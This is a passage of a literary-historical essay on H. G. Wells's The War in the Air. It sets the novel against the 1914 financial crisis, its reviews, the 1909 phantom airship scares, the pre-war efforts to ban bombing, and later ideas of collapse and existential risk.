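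### The financial crisis of 1914

The real panic came six years after the book, when Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July 1914 and investors across Europe scrambled for cash. Roberts, in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914*, counts more than fifty countries or colonies with bank runs and crashing asset prices. For six weeks in August and early September, every stock exchange in the world was shut except those of New Zealand and Tokyo and a mining exchange in Denver. London's had closed on 31 July, for the first time since 1801, according to the London Review of Books. Britain was not yet at war, which supports Wells's account in Chapter VIII, where the news alone causes credit to fail.

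People wanted gold, as Wells had predicted. According to NatWest Group's *August 1914*, the main British banks kept their gold and began paying large withdrawals mostly in five-pound notes, so Tom's complaint that the London banks "'ad got" all the gold would have been fair enough then. Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2019), in *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker*, explain that customers then took the notes to the Bank of England to exchange them for gold, and that its reserves fell by nearly two-thirds in the last days of July.

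But the government then closed the banks until 7 August, let debtors postpone payments, and issued new £1 and ten-shilling Treasury notes so that banks had something other than gold to hand out. There was no run when the banks reopened. The Bank of England bought trade bills that nobody else wanted, and by the end of August it may have held 40% of all the trade bills in the City. It later lent about £74 million to the firms that had guaranteed such bills, with repayment due a year after the war. Anson and colleagues report that no other financial institution failed after August, and the stock exchange reopened in January.

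Wells was right about how a panic would start and spread, but wrong to think it "incurable". Credit depends on people believing that they will be paid, and a government they trust can replace a broken private promise with its own. In Wells's defence, the Treasury had several days to prepare without being bombed, and a raid then could have made the rescue much harder. But to make the panic incurable, a raid would have had to stop the government from working altogether, which even the far heavier bombing of the 1940s did not do.

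### Why most states survived

By 1915 armies were deadlocked in trenches, as Bloch had predicted. *Science and the Great War* asks whether famine, national bankruptcy and the break-up of society would follow too. But Bloch had expected the deadlock to replace the killing. *War Prophecy Comes True*, a wartime newspaper article, quotes Vernon Kellogg's observation in the *Atlantic* that it had not.

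Roberts credits Britain's escape in 1914 to "massive and unprecedented state intervention", and much the same explains the years that followed. Governments borrowed, taxed and printed money on a scale that bankers had thought impossible. They took control of shipping and railways and rationed food. War work and the armies soon absorbed the unemployed, who in the novel are left starving in the streets. Britain could also buy food and munitions from the neutral United States. In the novel it has no neutral supplier, because the whole world is at war within hours.

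The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison argue that wealth also helped, because rich countries could spare more of their output for war and were better at keeping their cities fed. In poorer countries, peasants had little reason to sell grain when there was nothing to buy with the money, so they ate or kept it, and the towns went hungry. A complex economy had more parts that could fail, but it also had more ways to adapt, so the outcome was nearly the reverse of what Bloch and Wells expected.

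Russia, which Bloch had thought the safest, was the first to collapse. Bread shortages in Petrograd helped to bring down the tsar in 1917, and Pieczewski counts the upheavals in Russia and Germany among Bloch's correct predictions. Russia then suffered worthless money, civil war, typhus and a famine that killed about five million people, which is the closest real parallel to Wells's chain of disasters. Petrograd lost more than half its population, and when Wells visited in 1920 he found almost all the shops closed. But the Bolsheviks kept an army and a government going throughout, and by the end of 1922 they ruled most of the old empire.

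## How the book was read, before 1914 and in histories of global catastrophe

Readers in 1908 had no bombed cities or closed stock exchanges to compare with the novel, and reviewers could only guess how seriously to take it. Few of their reviews are easy to find today. The standard anthology of early criticism of Wells includes reviews of *In the Days of the Comet* (1906) and *Tono-Bungay* (1909), but none of *The War in the Air*.

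### The reviews

The fullest review appeared in a small-town New Zealand newspaper, the *Oamaru Mail*, on 7 December 1908, and is online at Papers Past as *Publications Received*. The reviewer says that some people take Wells seriously as a prophet because he suits their politics, and others because they think him a "revolutionary fanatic", while the average novel-reader knows him as a writer of thrilling stories. The reviewer leans towards the average reader's view, praising the air battles as so realistic that it is "a relief" to remember they are imaginary, and welcoming Bert as a bright spot in the gloom. The reviewer judges the book good "as a mere novel" and thinks it may provoke "healthy thought".

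The reviewer's one severe complaint is that the epilogue is an "insufferably tedious anticlimax". It offers little to a reader who wants a war story, since the fleets have gone, but Wells's argument had been leading to the ruins of Bun Hill. The reviewer does see a warning in the book, though mainly about Germany, and predicts that German military activity will add to the novel's interest. So will the recent warning from Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal who was campaigning for a much larger army to deter invasion.

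Wood quotes another review, from the literary monthly *The Bookman*, whose critic found in Bert "the follies, weaknesses, and general shortcomings of the human race". This reading makes the comedy part of the book's argument, whereas the New Zealand reviewer had enjoyed it as a rest from the horrors. The *Bookman* critic was probably closer to Wells's intention, since the novel's narrator says that the old civilization produced people like Bert by the million.

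Two reviews can't show how the wider public received the book, but it made money. Arnold Bennett recorded in his diary that it earned Wells £3,000, roughly what a skilled worker would have earned in thirty years. The Leipzig firm Tauchnitz also published a Continental edition in English in 1909.

The social reformer Beatrice Webb, who had fallen out with Wells over the running of the socialist Fabian Society, annoyed him by preferring *The War in the Air* to *Tono-Bungay*. The opposite preference was easier to defend among literary people. The Spectator's review "Tono-Bungay" (1909) called that book "in the main repellent" but also his most serious attempt at a novel so far. Wells agreed that it was his most serious attempt, and critics who wanted to discuss him as a novelist had little reason to return to *The War in the Air*.

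### Rudolf Martin's airships

The serial was about halfway through when, on 11 July 1908, the *Daily Mail* interviewed Rudolf Martin, who imagined a rather different air war. Martin was a German civil servant who had lost his post for publicly predicting the collapse of the Russian Empire. Holman describes his scheme in *Herr Martin's modest proposal* (Airminded, 2008). Martin thought Germany could, within two years, build enough airships to carry 350,000 soldiers from Calais to Dover at once, and as many again the same night. He expected this to lead to a perpetual alliance, with Britain ruling the seas and Germany the Continent.

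At fifty men to an airship, his first wave would have needed 7,000 airships, and Zeppelin's company only ever built about 120. But the idea matters for Wells's argument, because the endless war in his book depends on airships being unable to deliver an army. If they could, the Germans could have garrisoned New York and made the surrender hold.

The *Mail* printed Martin's interview beside comments from Major Baden Baden-Powell, a British aviation expert. He warned that Britain would no longer be an island in wartime and that a dozen dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful battleships, could do nothing against airships passing overhead. He wanted at least £100,000 for a British airship fleet. In its leading article, the paper said both men had let their imaginations run too fast, but it also wanted some money spent. It was confident that dreadnoughts were safe from bombing, and calmly conceded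 that airships could do "a good deal of damage" to industrial centres. Holman points out that Martin's plan was an old-fashioned invasion scare, including the landing at Dover, with airships in place of boats.

Alfred Gollin (1981), in *England Is No Longer an Island*, likewise dates the first realisation that an enemy might invade Britain by air to 1908. That October the government appointed a secret committee on aerial navigation. Its report, in January 1909, favoured building an airship for the Navy and ending the Army's experiments with aeroplanes, so officials were still far from expecting an aeroplane like the novel's Butteridge machine. Gollin also cites the French historian Élie Halévy as stressing the power of Wells's novel. In the spring of 1909, however, many people in Britain feared something other than what the novel described.

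### The phantom airships

On the night of 23 March 1909, a police constable named Kettle saw what he took for a cigar-shaped craft passing over Peterborough. Two people in the nearby town of March reported something similar two nights later. According to Airminded's *Repost* (2006), several dozen more sightings followed in April and May, mostly in East Anglia and South Wales. There were no German airships in the area. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fear of Floating* describes a witness who pointed out a supposed airship to a passing constable. The constable told the newspaper that it was a particularly bright star and had been there again on Thursday.

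The scare faded after Lord Northcliffe, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, telegraphed a rebuke from Berlin on 21 May. He complained that the Germans were beginning to think of England as a home of "mere nervous degenerates". He had done much to interest the public in flying, but he thought the airship stories distracted people from the real danger, Germany's naval programme.

In Airminded's *Post-blogging the 1909 scareships* (2009), Holman judges that the 1909 scare was about the first time the press had given extended coverage to a possible air threat to Britain, though not yet the threat of a knock-out blow. A second, more political wave of sightings came in the winter of 1912–13. Conservative newspapers and patriotic leagues used it to demand a far larger air force, much as they had used German shipbuilding to demand more dreadnoughts in 1909. Airminded's *scareships update* lists 135 sightings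 from the two scares, which Holman takes as evidence of a fear of espionage rather than bombing. His work on the 1913 panic adds fears of invasion and the loss of naval supremacy. If people did expect bombs, they expected them to fall on arsenals and dockyards, and few imagined that air attack might make the country collapse.

There is no good evidence that Wells's novel caused the phantom airship scares, though it may have made some sightings easier to believe. Wells had just described a secret German fleet in a popular magazine, but real Zeppelins were in the news and spy stories were popular, which is enough to explain the scares. Witnesses also reported solitary craft that seemed to be scouting. Someone who had taken their fears from Wells would more likely have worried about a fleet burning the city.

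### Attempts to ban bombing

Some people worried about bombing before 1914. The five-year ban agreed at The Hague in 1899 ran out in 1904, and the second conference renewed it in 1907 until the end of a third conference. Britain and the United States signed the renewal, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. The second conference also forbade armies to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase delegates chose with aircraft in mind.

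Neither rule would have done much to protect New York in the novel. Germany had not accepted the ban, and the city was arguably a defended place because the guns around it opened fire on the airships. The secrecy of Wells's arms race also suggests that a government has little reason to trust its rivals' promises about how they will use weapons it cannot see them building.

The Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner, winner of the 1905 Nobel Peace Prize, protested against arming aircraft in her 1912 pamphlet *Die Barbarisierung der Luft* ("The Barbarization of the Air"), published a year after Italian airmen dropped their first bombs in Libya. She wanted governments to keep aircraft out of war, but Wells thought a ban could not replace a world state, because separate governments would always be tempted to use them. The third Hague conference never met because the First World War began before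 it could be held.

### Wells returns to the theme

Wells remained sure of the novel as he aged. In the 1921 preface he allowed that readers might be amused to compare his guesses about aircraft with real ones, but he stood by the main thesis. In 1941, after the Blitz, he reprinted that preface unchanged and wrote, with understandable exasperation, that he had nothing to add except his epitaph about "damned fools". He had been less farsighted in *Anticipations* (1901), where he said only that somebody would very probably fly an aeroplane successfully before 1950.

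Wells also rewrote the story twice, each time changing what happens after the bombing. In *The World Set Free*, published a few months before the First World War, airmen drop atomic bombs by hand, and the bombs go on exploding for years. The destruction leads the surviving rulers to give up their separate sovereignty. The crucial difference is that rulers with enough authority to make such an agreement survive, whereas in *The War in the Air* the collapse removes them before they can learn from it.

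*The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) is closer to the earlier novel. A long war breaks out in 1940, economic life decays, and a plague kills about half of mankind. A historian again describes these events from a later world state, but this time Wells explains how that state came about. Airmen and technicians who control the remaining transport form a world government, and their air police put down resistance with sleeping gas.

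This fills the largest gap in the 1908 novel but partly contradicts its theory of war. Wells had earlier insisted that aircraft could destroy a city but not police it, and that no power could keep the air to itself for long. His airmen of 1933 police cities and keep control of the air. Wells makes this more believable by having the old states fall first, which leaves nobody able to build a rival fleet, but he still has to assume that nobody will build one later. He had adopted something like the monopoly of the air that George Griffith gave to his brotherhood in 1893.

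### A war story or a tract

Wells says little in *The War in the Air* about how to build a world state, which suggests that recommending one was not his chief purpose. Readers who know these later books could still take it as a tract for world government with a story attached, and K. recommended it in much that spirit in 1917. Wood quotes Robert Godwin, an admirer of Griffith, who complains that Wells was "always bent on instructing his readers in sociology", sometimes "with the subtlety of a blunt instrument". Wells would hardly have objected to the charge of instructing his readers. In his essay "The Contemporary Novel" he rejected the idea that fiction was only entertainment, and called the novel the only medium in which people could discuss most of the problems that social change was raising.

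I. F. Clarke places the book among the many stories of the next war, a genre he criticized for its brief battles and heroic individuals. Wood notes that critics have often treated Wells as the genre's great exception, but adds that Wells overestimated how cataclysmic modern war would be.

Wells's plot was more conventional, with a secret invention, a German surprise attack and an ordinary Englishman who kills the enemy commander and carries vital plans to the president. In a typical story of the kind Clarke describes, those plans would have won the war, but here they spread it to every parish with a workshop. The biographers Norman and Jeanne MacKenzie aptly wrote that Wells seemed to have shaken up *Kipps*, his 1905 social comedy, with *The War of the Worlds*.

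Holman writes on Airminded that his study of British fears of air attack begins in 1908 because of Wells and Martin. That is a fair starting point for a history of the idea, although the public in 1909 was mostly afraid of other things. The book is probably best described as a future-war story that goes beyond its genre about two-thirds of the way through, when the fighting stops mattering and Wells turns to what happens to everyone else.

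### Collapse and extinction

That last part of the novel also gives it a place in the history of thinking about global catastrophe. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) and Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) are histories of a related but narrower idea, that the human species could come to an end. Wells wrote about that possibility in his essay "The Extinction of Man" (1894), though not in *The War in the Air*. He argued that every earlier dominant animal had reached complete ascendancy on "the eve of its entire overthrow", and he considered whether ants, giant cuttlefish or a new disease might overthrow humans.

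He came back to the subject in *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902. He spent most of it arguing that science can find out about the future much as geology had found out about the distant past. Wells thought that human societies were like a heap of sand, whose shape can be predicted even though nobody can predict where one grain will fall. He even claimed that swapping Caesar, Napoleon and several others at birth would not have seriously changed the course of history. This fits awkwardly with the prince in *The War in the Air*, of whom Wells's historian says "He made the war".

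Near the end of the lecture, Wells admits that he cannot rule out something destroying the human race completely. He mentions a body from space, a pestilence, poison from a comet's tail, vapours from inside the earth, new predatory animals, and a drug or a "wrecking madness" in the minds of men. He also expects the sun to burn out eventually. But he says he does not believe in such an ending, because he believes in "the greatness of human destiny". He gives no further evidence and calls this belief a matter of faith.

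The list does not include war, unless "madness" covers it. By 1907 Wells had moved the danger from comets and predators to things that people build and run, such as armaments, newspapers and banks. He had also made the outcome less than total. The novel's historian mocks the Edwardians for assuming that they would "worry through", yet the novel's unexplained recovery looks like a remnant of Wells's faith of 1902.

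The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why the difference between collapse and extinction may matter so much. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people, he supposed, would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization was only a few thousand years old and the earth could remain habitable for another billion. If a few people survived, they might rebuild, and nearly all of that future would still be possible, whereas extinction would end it.

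On this view the disaster in Wells's novel is much closer to peace than to extinction, because people survive and have children. Bert and Edna raise seven. Someone who cares chiefly about the people who suffer and die will not find this very consoling, since a later world state does nothing for the dead of New York. Parfit's comparison also depends on the survivors recovering. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002, applied it both to extinction and to disasters that permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become. A collapse from which nobody ever recovered could therefore qualify.

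The novel describes a different kind of collapse depending on whose account the reader accepts. The historian sees the war as a terrible interruption between two civilizations. Tom has seen only thirty years of decline and cannot know that the historian's world will ever exist.
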